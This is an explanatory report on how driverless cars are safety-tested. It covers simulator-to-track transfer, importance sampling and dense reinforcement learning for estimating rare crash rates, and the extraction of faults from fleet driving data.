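In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether failures found in a simulator recur with a real car. They built a detailed digital copy of part of a test track in Concord, California, and ran Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo, in the simulator and on the real track. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on.

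The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. Of 1,294 simulated runs, about 2% were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases to repeat on the track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform:

| Result in the simulator | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
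|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the five unsafe runs ended in a collision with the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 were also safe on the track, so the simulator was useful for choosing which cases to try. Track testing takes a lot of labor. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs.

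The 62.5% comes from only eight runs, which repeat two cases of one scenario. With so few runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths. The researchers also left out a group of unsafe cases in which the pedestrian set off late, because these were harder to stage with the track equipment. The figure is a useful first measurement, but it can't be applied to simulated failures in general.

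The exception among the safe cases shows the risk of relying on the simulator alone. In one track run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, although the closest distance in the simulator had been 5.85 metres. Track results also varied widely. In five runs of another case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres.

To find out how much of the gap came from the simulator, Fremont and colleagues took the pedestrian's actual timing from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. They measured the average and worst differences between the car's paths over the whole drive. Both measures combine position and timing, so their units are metres or seconds. The average difference between track and simulator was 0.9 to 1.4, but the worst was 5 to 11. Repeated simulations of the same run differed from one another, with the worst difference averaging up to 3.7. The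 simulator was deterministic, so this variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

The team replayed the data to find out why the car failed on the track. In four of the six unsafe runs, the likely cause was the planning software, which switched between yielding to the pedestrian and passing first. In another, the software predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, the software had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Knowing the cause helps engineers judge whether a failure found in simulation would also happen in the real world, because a planning fault probably doesn't depend on small errors in the simulated images, while a detection fault may.

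### Real cars in virtual traffic

Mixed platforms put a real car on a track and add virtual vehicles to the data its software receives. The test involves real brakes and tyres, but a crash with an aggressive virtual driver can't damage the car. Researchers have used this kind of set-up for track tests of dense reinforcement learning, a faster way to train adversarial traffic.

*VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that also includes real vehicles, mannequins, remote drivers and a driverless target with a foam body. The software controlling the other vehicles becomes more aggressive when the car under test is coping well. The platform counts a moment as hazardous if two vehicles would collide within 2.5 seconds at their current speeds. Adversarial traffic raised the frequency of such moments from 2.64% to 5.80%. In one test, the car merged without leaving enough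 room for an accelerating vehicle, and the two sideswiped each other.

A trial of cooperative driving on the platform, in which three real and three virtual vehicles negotiated an intersection, revealed a problem that simulation had missed. One car slowed more gently than it had in the simulator, which caused another to brake suddenly in the middle of the intersection. A search in the simulator alone would probably not have found this, because the trigger was a difference between simulated and real braking.

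To check the platform's realism, Cui and colleagues repeated five ordinary manoeuvres, such as lane changes and unprotected left turns, with real vehicles only. The paths from the two kinds of test correlated at 0.985 to 0.993. However, the researchers aligned the recordings in time before comparing them, which removes some of the delays that can decide whether a car stops. They also report stronger oscillations on the mixed platform, mainly because of system delays and simplified models of the other vehicles. The comparison covered ordinary driving, so it doesn't show that the platform's crashes are realistic.

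Other platforms have less supporting evidence. *METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform that connects a simulator to commercial cars, including Tesla's Model 3. The platform uses a language model to propose a threatening vehicle, then adds others whose paths make a collision more likely. The short paper describes the design but reports no test results.

### Generated worlds

Companies now also use generative models to build the simulated world itself. Waymo announced its World Model in February 2026 and says it can create realistic scenes of events too rare for its cars to have recorded. Engineers could then test situations that AdvSim and STRIVE can't produce, because those methods start from real traffic. But generated scenes are harder to check, since engineers may have no recording of a similar event to compare them with. For example, a generated flood may look convincing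 even though the water reflects laser light incorrectly.

Waabi, which develops driverless trucks, claims a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator. A high average can hide large errors at critical moments. In one of Fremont and colleagues' safe runs, the average difference between the track and the simulator was 1.1, but the worst was 5.9. If Waabi's remaining 0.3% comes mostly from hard braking or poor visibility, the simulator could be least reliable in the conditions where trucks are most likely to crash.

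Both companies would have stronger evidence if they measured transfer rates, like the one from Concord, across many more scenarios. They would need to measure what share of failures found in the simulator recur with a real vehicle, and what share of simulated passes turn out to be failures with one. The second share matters more for safety, because engineers usually investigate a simulated crash but have little reason to recheck a pass.

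## Can adversarial tests show how often a system will fail?

If an adversary makes a car crash in 30% of its runs, that shows the car can crash. We can't estimate crashes per mile from the 30% alone, because it also depends on how aggressive the adversary was.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, put the planning software of a commercial driverless truck through a simulated cut-in. They added errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position, and the share of runs with a collision depended on where the errors came from:

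| Source of the errors | Runs | Share with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from a noise model | 2,000 | 0% |
| A generative model, retrained repeatedly on its most dangerous runs | 300 | 3.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |

The truck's software was the same in every row. Adaptive stress testing reached 94.6% partly by using errors that are far less likely under the noise model than those in the row above. Even the zero is weak evidence, because 2,000 runs without a collision give 95% confidence only that the probability of a collision in any one run is below about 0.15%, by the same calculation as for miles without a death.

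A failure rate per mile also depends on how often the system meets the situation being tested. If a truck meets a cut-in every 10 miles and crashes in one cut-in out of a million, it has one such crash every 10 million miles. The hard part is estimating the probability of a crash in each cut-in.

### The cost of plain sampling

In plain sampling, the tester draws every run from a model of ordinary traffic, called p, and counts the failures. Let f be the probability that a run fails. Each run scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, so the variance of a score is f(1 − f). The average of N independent runs has a variance of f(1 − f)/N, and its standard error is the square root of that. Dividing by f gives the relative standard error:

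√(f(1 − f)/N) / f = √((1 − f)/(fN)) ≈ 1/√(fN).

To bring this down to a chosen value e, the tester needs

N ≈ 1/(f·e²).

For a failure probability of one in a million and a relative standard error of 10%, the number of runs needed, N, is 1/(0.000001 × 0.01), or 100 million. Those runs would contain about 100 failures, and a random count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10, or 10%.

Warner and colleagues' 2,000 plain runs took 26 hours, or about 47 seconds each. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine 150 years. A thousand machines would take 55 days and cost about $1.6 million at the cloud price in the paper. A large developer could afford that once, but not for every scenario and every release.

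### Weighting harsher runs

*Importance sampling* needs far fewer runs. The tester draws them from a harsher distribution, q, in which failures are common. Each failure then counts only as much as its *weight*, p/q, which is its probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the test. If I is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for any other, then

f = Σ p·I = Σ q·(p/q)·I,

where the sums cover all possible runs. The last expression is the average of (p/q)·I over runs from q, so the tester can estimate f by averaging the weighted scores.

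Suppose there are only four kinds of cut-in, and the car crashes in two of them:

| Cut-in | Probability in traffic, p | Probability in the test, q | Weight, p/q | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9898 | 0.6 | 1.65 | Safe |
| Tight | 0.0100 | 0.2 | 0.05 | Safe |
| Tight, with hard braking | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | Crash |
| Tight, against a low sun | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | Crash |

In ordinary traffic, the car crashes in one in 5,000 cut-ins, a rate of 0.0002. In 1,000 runs from q, it crashes about 200 times. Weighting each crash by 0.001 gives an estimate of 200 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.0002, which matches the true rate. The unweighted crash rate of 20% is a thousand times too high. The estimate has a relative standard error of about 6%, and plain sampling would need 1.25 million runs to match that precision.

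Suppose the tester doesn't suspect that the sun matters, and q includes it in only one run out of 100,000. A crash against a low sun then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.00001 = 10. If 100 testers each carry out 1,000 runs, about 99 of them never see this crash. They estimate a failure probability of about 0.0001, half the true value. The remaining tester sees it once, which adds 10 / 1,000 = 0.01 and raises the estimate to 0.0101, about 50 times the true value.

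The 100 estimates still average 0.0002, the correct value, so the method is *unbiased*. But none of the testers gets close to that value, and the 99 who miss the crash calculate a relative standard error of only about 10%, so they can't tell from their results that their estimates are wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem *under-coverage* and notes that it can ruin an estimate even when the test produces more failures.

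The choice of q is therefore critical. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) explains that the ideal q would produce only failures, in proportion to their probabilities in ordinary traffic. Every weight would then equal f, so a single run would give f exactly. Constructing this q requires already knowing f, so researchers try to approximate it.

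Long scenarios make this harder, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its steps. Suppose an adversary slightly changes the odds at each of 200 steps, so that every step has a weight of either 0.95 or 1.05. A run's weight could then range from 0.00004 to 17,000, and a few runs could dominate the average.

In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) limit the weight of each step by not letting the adversary make any action too improbable. They tested this in a small grid world where a software agent has to reach a square without running into lava. The method needed 552 runs on average to settle on a failure probability of about 0.4%, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling. But failures that common are fairly easy to sample, so this is little evidence of how well the method works for one-in-a-million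 events.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, dealt with long scenarios by changing the traffic at only a few moments. Their method works as follows:

1. The researchers build the traffic model p from recorded driving in Michigan. Every tenth of a second, it gives the probability of each manoeuvre a driver might make, which can be a lane change to either side or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking.
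2. A program estimates the risk of a crash within about the next second. It removes the moments when the risk is negligible from the training data and joins the remaining ones together. In the highway simulations, this removed at least 99.7% of all time steps.
3. At each remaining moment, the program picks out the most threatening vehicle and a dangerous manoeuvre for it. A neural network sets the probability that the vehicle makes this manoeuvre. All the other vehicles drive normally.
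4. The network receives a penalty for each crash, and the penalty grows with the crash's weight. It therefore learns to test more often the crashes that would otherwise have large weights and make the estimate erratic.
5. The car drives in this traffic, and the researchers correct its crash rate with the weights.

For example, ordinary drivers might make a certain manoeuvre at one such moment in 10,000, while the network has a vehicle make it at one in five. If the vehicle makes the manoeuvre, the weight is 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. If it doesn't, the weight is 0.9999 / 0.8, or about 1.25. When the network doesn't alter the traffic, the weight is 1, so those moments add no variation.

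The second step makes the training data "dense". When crashes are extremely rare, almost all the data come from moments when nothing the other vehicles did could have caused one. Feng and colleagues trained two networks to cause a simulated car to crash. The one that learned from all the data made no progress, while the one that learned only from the critical moments succeeded.

The researchers also had to prevent under-coverage. If the network gathers its own training data and stops trying some manoeuvre, the data will miss the crashes that manoeuvre would have caused. A version trained this way underestimated the crash rate, so they gathered the data with a fixed rule that made the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time, whatever the network had learned.

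### How much faster it was

On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of runs in adversarial traffic and 0.0000158% of runs in ordinary traffic, a rate about 20,000 times lower. After weighting, the adversarial runs gave the same crash rate as the ordinary ones, within the precision of the test. This is a demanding check because the ordinary rate came from 234 million runs.

The table shows how many tests each method needed for an estimate accurate to within 30% either way at 90% confidence:

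| Test | Plain sampling | Dense reinforcement learning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

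The reported speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times comes from these results. The counts exclude the runs that trained the network on a cluster of 500 processor cores, but a tester can reuse the trained traffic on other cars. A second simulated car also needed about 1,000 times fewer tests, without retraining.

In the track tests, a Lincoln MKZ with open-source driving software drove among virtual vehicles on a 4 km highway loop in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and at Mcity, an urban test track in Ann Arbor. The much larger speed-ups there need more caution. Feng and colleagues estimated that realistic traffic would still have required around 10,000 loops, too many for a university team, so they used a simpler traffic model. The comparison figures of 25 million and 21 million loops must be calculations, since nobody could drive that many. The track estimates therefore lack the direct count that confirms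 the simulation results.

The simulator also sent the car the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the test covered the car's planning, steering and brakes, but not whether its own sensors would have detected the other traffic.

### Adapting the test to each car

Later work showed that adversarial traffic designed around one car can give the wrong crash rate for another. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested simulated cars as they overtook two other vehicles. They first designed the adversarial traffic around a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the car under test. The estimate never settled on the true crash rate, probably because the traffic rarely created situations that were dangerous for the tested car but harmless for the surrogate, which is another case of under-coverage.

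They then combined three surrogates with different driving styles, which corrected the estimate for all three cars they tested. Adjusting the mix to suit each car reduced the number of tests by a further 22% to 38%:

| Car under test | Plain sampling | Equal mix | Adjusted mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard driver model | 123 million | 4.5 million | 2.8 million |
| The same model with other settings | 70 million | 1.9 million | 1.5 million |
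| Car trained by reinforcement learning | 157 million | 5.7 million | 3.7 million |

One surrogate was identical to the first car, so the trained car in the last row is a better test of how the method handles an unfamiliar system. With that car, the adjusted mix was still 43 times as fast as plain sampling, a useful gain but far below the thousandfold speed-ups of 2023. The scenarios and the way of building the traffic differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that developers shouldn't expect that much in every case.

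The method also relies on at least one surrogate identifying each situation that is dangerous for the car under test. The tester can't confirm this in advance for a new car.

### Learning a harsher distribution

O'Kelly and colleagues used importance sampling on a complete driving system five years before the *Nature* paper by Feng and colleagues. They learned p from video recordings of a Californian highway and tested a car among five other vehicles in a photorealistic simulator. Their adversary sets the other vehicles' starting positions, speeds and driving styles before each run and doesn't intervene afterwards.

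They used the *cross-entropy method* to find q. The program draws a batch of runs, selects the most dangerous 1%, for example, and shifts the distribution towards them, using weights to account for p. Then it draws the next batch from the new distribution. After many rounds, the other vehicles tended to box the car in, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

The final distribution produced between 2 and 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling, but it may not save any runs overall once the runs used to learn it are counted. In one experiment, the program used 500,000 runs to learn the distribution and another 100,000 to make the estimate, which had a standard error of 8.9 per million. Plain sampling had a standard error of 14.1 per million with 100,000 runs, and would have had one of about 5.8 per million with all 600,000.

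The results were better for a car that steered from camera images, where learning took only 20,000 runs. However, all four importance-sampling estimates for this car were lower than the plain ones. The widest gap was between an importance-sampling estimate of 190 dangerous events per million runs and a plain estimate of 432, about two and a half times the combined standard error. Either chance or under-coverage could explain this gap.

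### Neural bridge sampling

A tester can also estimate the probability of a rare failure from the probabilities of more common events that lead to it. Suppose the car comes within 10 metres of another vehicle in one run out of 100. In one out of 100 of those runs it comes within 3 metres, and one out of 100 of those ends in a collision. The probability of a collision is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. By the earlier formula, estimating each factor to within 10% takes 10,000 runs. If the tester can draw independent runs at every stage, 30,000 runs are enough to estimate the product to within about 17%. Plain sampling would need about 33 million runs for the same precision.

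This approach is called *multilevel splitting*. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced its fixed cut-offs with a gradual shift from ordinary runs to failures. At each stage, they sample runs in proportion to

p × exp(−β × margin),

where the margin measures how far a run was from failing and is zero for a failure. When β is zero, this is ordinary traffic. As β rises, runs with a large margin become rarer until mostly failures remain. The program chooses each increase in β from the results so far, then uses the slope of the margin to move the runs towards failure.

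It also has to estimate the ratio between each stage and the next, and the product of these ratios gives the failure probability. The estimate is accurate only if neighbouring stages overlap. A neural network therefore transforms the runs from each stage into a similar shape, which increases the overlap with relatively few extra simulations.

Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows the typical error as a percentage of the true value (the square root of the mean squared error in the paper):

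| System | True failure probability | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing, first design | 23 per million | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 240 per million | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Car climbing a hill | 16 per million | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing program A | About 25 per million | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing program B | About 9.5 per million | 98% | 90% | 35% |

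Neural bridge sampling had the smallest error in every row, but its errors of 31% to 48% were still large. On the hill, where the failures formed a thin, irregular region, multilevel splitting was worse than plain sampling. Plain sampling was also more efficient in an artificial test when failures were more common than about one in 1,000. The advantage of neural bridge sampling grows roughly as 1/(f·(log f)²), where f is the probability of failure, so it is about 250 times larger for a one-in-a-million failure than for a one-in-1,000 failure.

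The racing programs show why the effort can be worthwhile. Their average scores were almost identical, at 903 and 899, but A had a disastrous run more than twice as often as B. A developer comparing only their average scores would have had no reason to prefer B.

### Unbiased relative to the traffic model

Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that their estimates have the same average as tests in simulated ordinary traffic. The guarantee therefore covers only agreement between simulations. They also argue that results in the simulated traffic can represent safety on real roads, because the traffic comes from recorded driving. This separate claim depends on how well p describes real traffic.

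Some failures may have zero probability under p. If the adversary provokes one, its weight is 0/q = 0, so it adds nothing to the estimate. Feng and colleagues varied the other vehicles and the road layout but not the weather, so a car's estimated crash rate would not rise even if it often crashed on ice.

The car climbing a hill is an example of this gap. Earlier researchers had proved that its controller always succeeds when the car starts from rest within a given stretch of the slope. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed instead, and it failed 16 times per million runs. If the car had always started from rest in their model, every sampling method would have estimated a failure probability of zero.

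The model p can also include a failure but give it the wrong probability. In the cut-in example, suppose drivers combine a tight gap with hard braking three times as often as the model assumes. The true crash probability is then 0.0004, but the tester still estimates 0.0002. A hundred times as many runs would reduce the relative standard error from 6% to 0.6%, but the estimate would still be about half the true probability.

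The probabilities are hard to estimate because the manoeuvres that matter most are also rare in the recordings. By the formula for plain sampling, estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million manoeuvre to within 10% takes recordings of 100 million cut-ins. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs needed, but not the number of recordings.

Modellers need less data if they estimate common behaviours separately and multiply the probabilities. If one driver in 1,000 leaves a very small gap and one in 1,000 brakes hard, multiplying gives a probability of one in a million that a driver does both. But if 1% of the drivers who leave a small gap also brake hard, the true probability is ten times as high.

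Feng and colleagues' highway result can't show whether the simulated car is safer than human drivers, though it could easily be misread that way. Converted to miles, the result is one crash every 1.6 million miles, while the paper's figure for the average American driver is about one every 530,000. The human figure covers every kind of road and weather, but the car drove only on a two-lane highway among simulated vehicles. Feng and colleagues don't compare the two rates.

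O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is meaningful only if testers can estimate p from data, but say the search still finds dangerous scenarios when p is inaccurate. Sinha and colleagues warn that people could become overconfident if p doesn't match the real world. They suggest calculating the highest failure probability over a range of plausible traffic models, and monitoring systems in use for conditions the model doesn't cover.

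With importance sampling, a tester can try other traffic models without new runs, because p affects only the weights. In the cut-in example, the tester can triple the weight of each hard-braking crash from 0.001 to 0.003 and recalculate. The estimate from the 200 recorded crashes is then (100 × 0.003 + 100 × 0.001) / 1,000 = 0.0004. A tester who is unsure how often drivers brake this hard can therefore report a range of 0.0002 to 0.0004 instead of a single figure. Recalculating can't account for kinds of failure that never appeared in the runs.

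Warner and colleagues avoid measuring p by using a noise model that represents the largest errors their specification allows. They reason that a sensor within the specification should be at least as safe as the simulations suggest. This is reasonable if smaller errors are always less dangerous. But the model draws a new error at every step, and a small error that persists might be more dangerous than larger ones that cancel out.

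## How are issues extracted from operating data?

A traffic model can't give the probability of a failure it leaves out, so developers also search records of real driving. Almost all of these records show nothing going wrong, and a large fleet produces far more than engineers can watch. *Issue extraction* turns the records into a list of distinct faults, each with a description, a likely cause and a rank.

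### One event, from the road to the list

Suppose a driverless car is on a motorway in the evening, with the sun low ahead of it. A van cuts in. The car reacts half a second late, brakes at 6 m/s² and avoids the van by 2 metres. Nobody is hurt and nobody complains. The near miss could still reach the engineers' list as follows:

1. *Trigger.* A program on the car detects the hard braking and marks the moment.
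2. *Upload.* The car saves its sensor data from 20 seconds before the braking to 10 seconds after, and sends the clip to the developer.
3. *Labelling.* A model too large to run on the car marks every vehicle in the clip. It can use later frames to correct earlier ones, so it can often place the van at moments when the car's own software had lost it.
4. *Search.* Engineers look for other recordings of vehicles cutting in against a low sun, including those in which the car reacted on time.
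5. *Grouping.* They put the clips that seem to share a fault under one entry, so that 24 near misses don't become 24 issues.
6. *Cause.* They work out which part of the system went wrong.
7. *Ranking.* They estimate how much harm the fault could do and how often the car meets the situation.

Extracting issues starts a loop that companies often call a *data flywheel*. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a pipeline that finds wrong predictions or labels in use, sends them back for relabelling, then retrains and redeploys the model.

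### What makes a car save a recording

Hard braking is the simplest trigger. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the definition California adopted that month. The car must lose at least 3 m/s while slowing at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. The car in the example meets this definition after half a second of braking. If it had never detected the van, it would not have braked, so this trigger misses the worst version of the same fault. It also picks up many stops that were the right response.

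A human takeover can reveal mistakes that involve no braking, such as drifting towards the wrong lane. But drivers also take over because they are nervous or want to park, and the recording doesn't show what the car would have done otherwise. To find out, engineers have to run the software in a simulated copy of the event. A car with nobody at the wheel has no takeovers, so its requests for remote help are the nearest substitute.

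In a *silent comparison*, often called shadow mode, a second driving program receives the same sensor data but does not control the car. The car saves a clip when the second program's plan differs enough from what the driver or the released software does. At the cut-in, a newer version might have started braking 0.4 seconds sooner. It might also brake for the shadow of a bridge, so a disagreement shows only that one of the two is probably wrong. The comparison is valid for a few seconds at most, because the surrounding traffic responds to what the car actually does, not to the second program's plan.

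Silent comparison can't reveal a mistake that both programs make, because their outputs match. If each program misses one stopped vehicle in 10,000, and half of those misses come from a gap common to both programs' training data, the comparison won't reveal that half however far the fleet drives.

Another kind of trigger comes from the developer's safety argument. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls for a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. A *safety performance indicator* measures whether one of those claims still holds in use. One claim might be that the car detects pedestrians in daylight at least 40 metres away in all but 1 encounter in 10,000. If the fleet records 30 late detections in 100,000 encounters, three times the limit, the claim is almost certainly false, even if the cars have hit nobody.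 Three late detections in 10,000 encounters would be much weaker evidence, because a car that just met the limit would have at least that many about 8% of the time.

Such indicators can cover assumptions about things outside the car. In the San Francisco power failure, an indicator for how long cars waited for remote helpers could have exposed the backlog while it was still small. California now requires manufacturers to describe their safety cases when they apply for permits. The *Final Statement of Reasons* from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles says that manufacturers must refine their safety cases throughout the system's life. The department doesn't prescribe a particular standard.

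### A hundred problems in 10 million clips

Suppose the fleet has sent back 10 million clips, and 100 of them show a real problem. A detector finds 95% of the real problems, which is its *recall*, and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless clips. It returns 95 real problems and 1% of 9,999,900 harmless clips, or about 100,000 false alarms. The share of flagged clips that are real, called the *precision*, is

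95 / (95 + 100,000) ≈ 0.1%.

The detector is accurate on individual clips, but harmless clips outnumber real problems by 100,000 to 1, so an engineer would have to watch about 1,050 flagged clips to find one problem.

A second detector can check only what the first one flagged. If it has 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate on those clips, people can review the remainder. The last column assumes three minutes of human review per clip:

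| Clips left | Real problems | False alarms | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% | 500,000 hours |
| After the first detector | 95 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 5,000 hours |
| After the second detector | 86 | 1,000 | 8% | 54 hours |

The second stage discards about nine real problems and saves nearly 5,000 hours of review. It saves this much time only if the two detectors make different mistakes. If both mistake clouds of steam for obstacles, the second might pass 20% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%. People would then have to spend about 1,000 hours reviewing 20,000 clips.

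Recall is much harder to check than precision. Engineers can measure precision by reviewing the flagged clips, but the five problems that the first detector missed are among 9.9 million unflagged clips. A random sample of 1,000 of these would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing one of the five. Developers can insert clips of known problems and count how many the detector finds, but this measures recall only for problems they already know about.

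### An open data engine

Companies keep their data systems private, so outsiders can rarely check how well such filters work. *Mcity Data Engine* (Bogdoll, Ananta and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source system that covers every stage from collecting data to deploying the retrained model. The researchers tested it on data from fixed fisheye cameras above intersections in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to improve a small neural network that detects pedestrians and cyclists.

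The system finds useful images with *open-vocabulary* models, which search for whatever objects a user names in ordinary words. Bogdoll and colleagues tested twelve of these models on images that people had already labelled. Three couldn't detect pedestrians or cyclists. The five they chose each found 25% to 44% of the people in the images, and only 0.8% to 18% of their detections were correct. The system therefore keeps a detection only if at least three of the five models detect the same object.

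The vote removed 57% of the images because they contained no pedestrians or cyclists. Keeping only images with several people in them removed 99.3% of the total. The researchers then labelled 100 of the remaining images by hand, which roughly doubled the number of labelled people, and retrained the network. Training produces many successive versions of a network, and the result depended on which one they kept. The table shows the change from the network trained on the original images alone:

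| Version kept for | Average precision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average precision | +17.5% | +4.2% | −2.5% |
| Best balance of measures | +14.5% | −6.1% | +12.8% |
| Highest recall | −9.9% | −39.2% | +26.1% |

Average precision summarises performance over many confidence settings, while the other two columns apply to a single setting. The version with the largest gain in average precision missed slightly more people than before. Bogdoll and colleagues prefer the version in the middle row because they want to miss few pedestrians without raising too many false alarms. These figures exclude people in dense crowds. Including them reduced the largest gain in average precision to 6.9%.

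The experiment shows that labelling 100 well-filled images can help, but it doesn't show how much the selection contributed, because the researchers didn't compare these images with 100 chosen at random. They also used the same validation images to pick the best versions and to measure the gains, which tends to overstate the gains. They ran the loop only once.

Voting can miss people who are present, and the filtering figures don't count these misses. If the five models made their mistakes independently, at least three would agree on only about 19% of the people present. In practice they probably agree more often, because some people are easy for every model to detect. A child half hidden behind a parked car may get one vote or none, yet images of such children are the most useful for training the network. Voting works well for collecting more examples of pedestrians, but it would be a poor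 way to find those who are hardest to detect.

### From a clip to a fault

Once engineers have confirmed one problem, they can search for others like it. Motional's *Technically Speaking* (2021) describes an early version of this at the driverless taxi company. Its engineers wrote database queries that combined many attributes, such as a query for jaywalking pedestrians close to the car whose movements the software had predicted badly. Clips in which the software had failed to detect a pedestrian went to human labellers, while a more powerful perception system could automatically label those in which it had only predicted the wrong path. Engineers could then run the query on every new drive.

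Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes Meteor, a system that automates more of the work. Mobileye says more than 8 million vehicles upload data to it every day. Meteor starts with a failure and proposes a reason for it. In Mobileye's example, the proposed reason is that the software gives too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the road. Meteor then writes queries to retrieve scenes that could support or contradict this explanation, and checks whether the weakness is systematic. If it is, Meteor collects examples for training, and a second tool, Genario, generates synthetic versions with other weather, lighting and obstacle shapes. Mobileye gives no figures for how often Meteor's explanations are right.

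Such a search has to include successes. In the motorway case, suppose engineers find 400 cut-ins against a low sun, and the car reacted late in 24 of them, or 6%. Among 4,000 other cut-ins, it reacted late in 40, or 1%. This suggests that the sun matters. If the second rate had also been 6%, the sun would probably be irrelevant, even though the car still reacted late 24 times against a low sun.

Mobileye says Meteor doesn't pursue "black swan" events, meaning combinations of rare conditions that will essentially never recur. This is sensible for training, since a network learns little from one example. But *Positive Trust Balance* warned that such events might account for much of the danger. If they do, a system that keeps only repeatable failures will discard important evidence. Developers could at least count the discarded events to see whether the number is falling.

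Grouping clips by how they look can also mislead, because a fault can have several symptoms and share them with other faults. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the California State Assembly, the cause was a diagnostic check that could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location. The check shut the driving system down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. From the outside, the crash looked like a steering or perception failure. The same fault on an empty, straight road might have caused only an unexplained stop, and a program that grouped clips by appearance would have put the two events under different issues.

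Engineers can separate causes by replaying a clip and correcting one part of the system at a time. If they give the planning software the van's true position and it brakes in time, the fault lies in perception. If it still brakes late, they look at the planner. The method works less well when several parts each contribute a small delay, since correcting any one of them may prevent the near miss.

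### Which issue comes first

A list sorted by the number of clips puts common annoyances at the top, while sorting by the worst possible outcome favours events that may never happen. Developers can combine the two by estimating the harm expected over a given distance:

encounters × share that go wrong × share of those that injure someone.

The first factor is the *exposure*, or how often the car meets the situation. In this invented example, it is the number of encounters per million miles:

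| Issue | Encounters | Go wrong | Of those, injure | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitates at a green light | 10,000 | 5% | 0.01% | 0.05 |
| Brakes late against a low sun | 500 | 6% | 1% | 0.3 |
| Drives into floodwater | 0.2 | 50% | 20% | 0.02 |

The green light produces the most clips and the flood has the worst outcomes, but late braking is expected to injure the most people. This order depends on conditions. In a week of storms, the car might encounter 100 times as many floods, which would raise the expected injuries from 0.02 to 2 per million miles and put floods first. A developer that ranks issues by the past year's average may postpone a repair it needs before the next rainy season, or before it expands to a wetter city.

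The third factor is usually the least certain. Most issues have injured nobody when engineers first rank them, so engineers estimate it from simulated variations of the event or from crash data for human drivers.

### How Tesla and Waymo collect failures

Tesla has the largest supply of driving data, because its customers supervise the system in their own cars. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the company had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026 and was aiming for 10 billion as a threshold for safe unsupervised driving. A fleet of this size will meet very rare situations many times, but it also makes the base-rate problem worse. If drivers took over once every 100 miles, 9 billion miles would contain 90 million takeovers. Tesla would have to work out which of them prevented a crash, and the number of miles doesn't measure how well it does this.

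Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a December 2025 company post, describes a separate model called the Critic, which looks for poor driving in the records of the company's driverless cars. The full-sized Critic is too large to run on hundreds of millions of miles of driving, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate it. Waymo's "outer learning loop" starts when the Critic flags an event. Other software generates better ways of handling the event, and the driving model learns from these. The new version then drives in a simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem was fixed.

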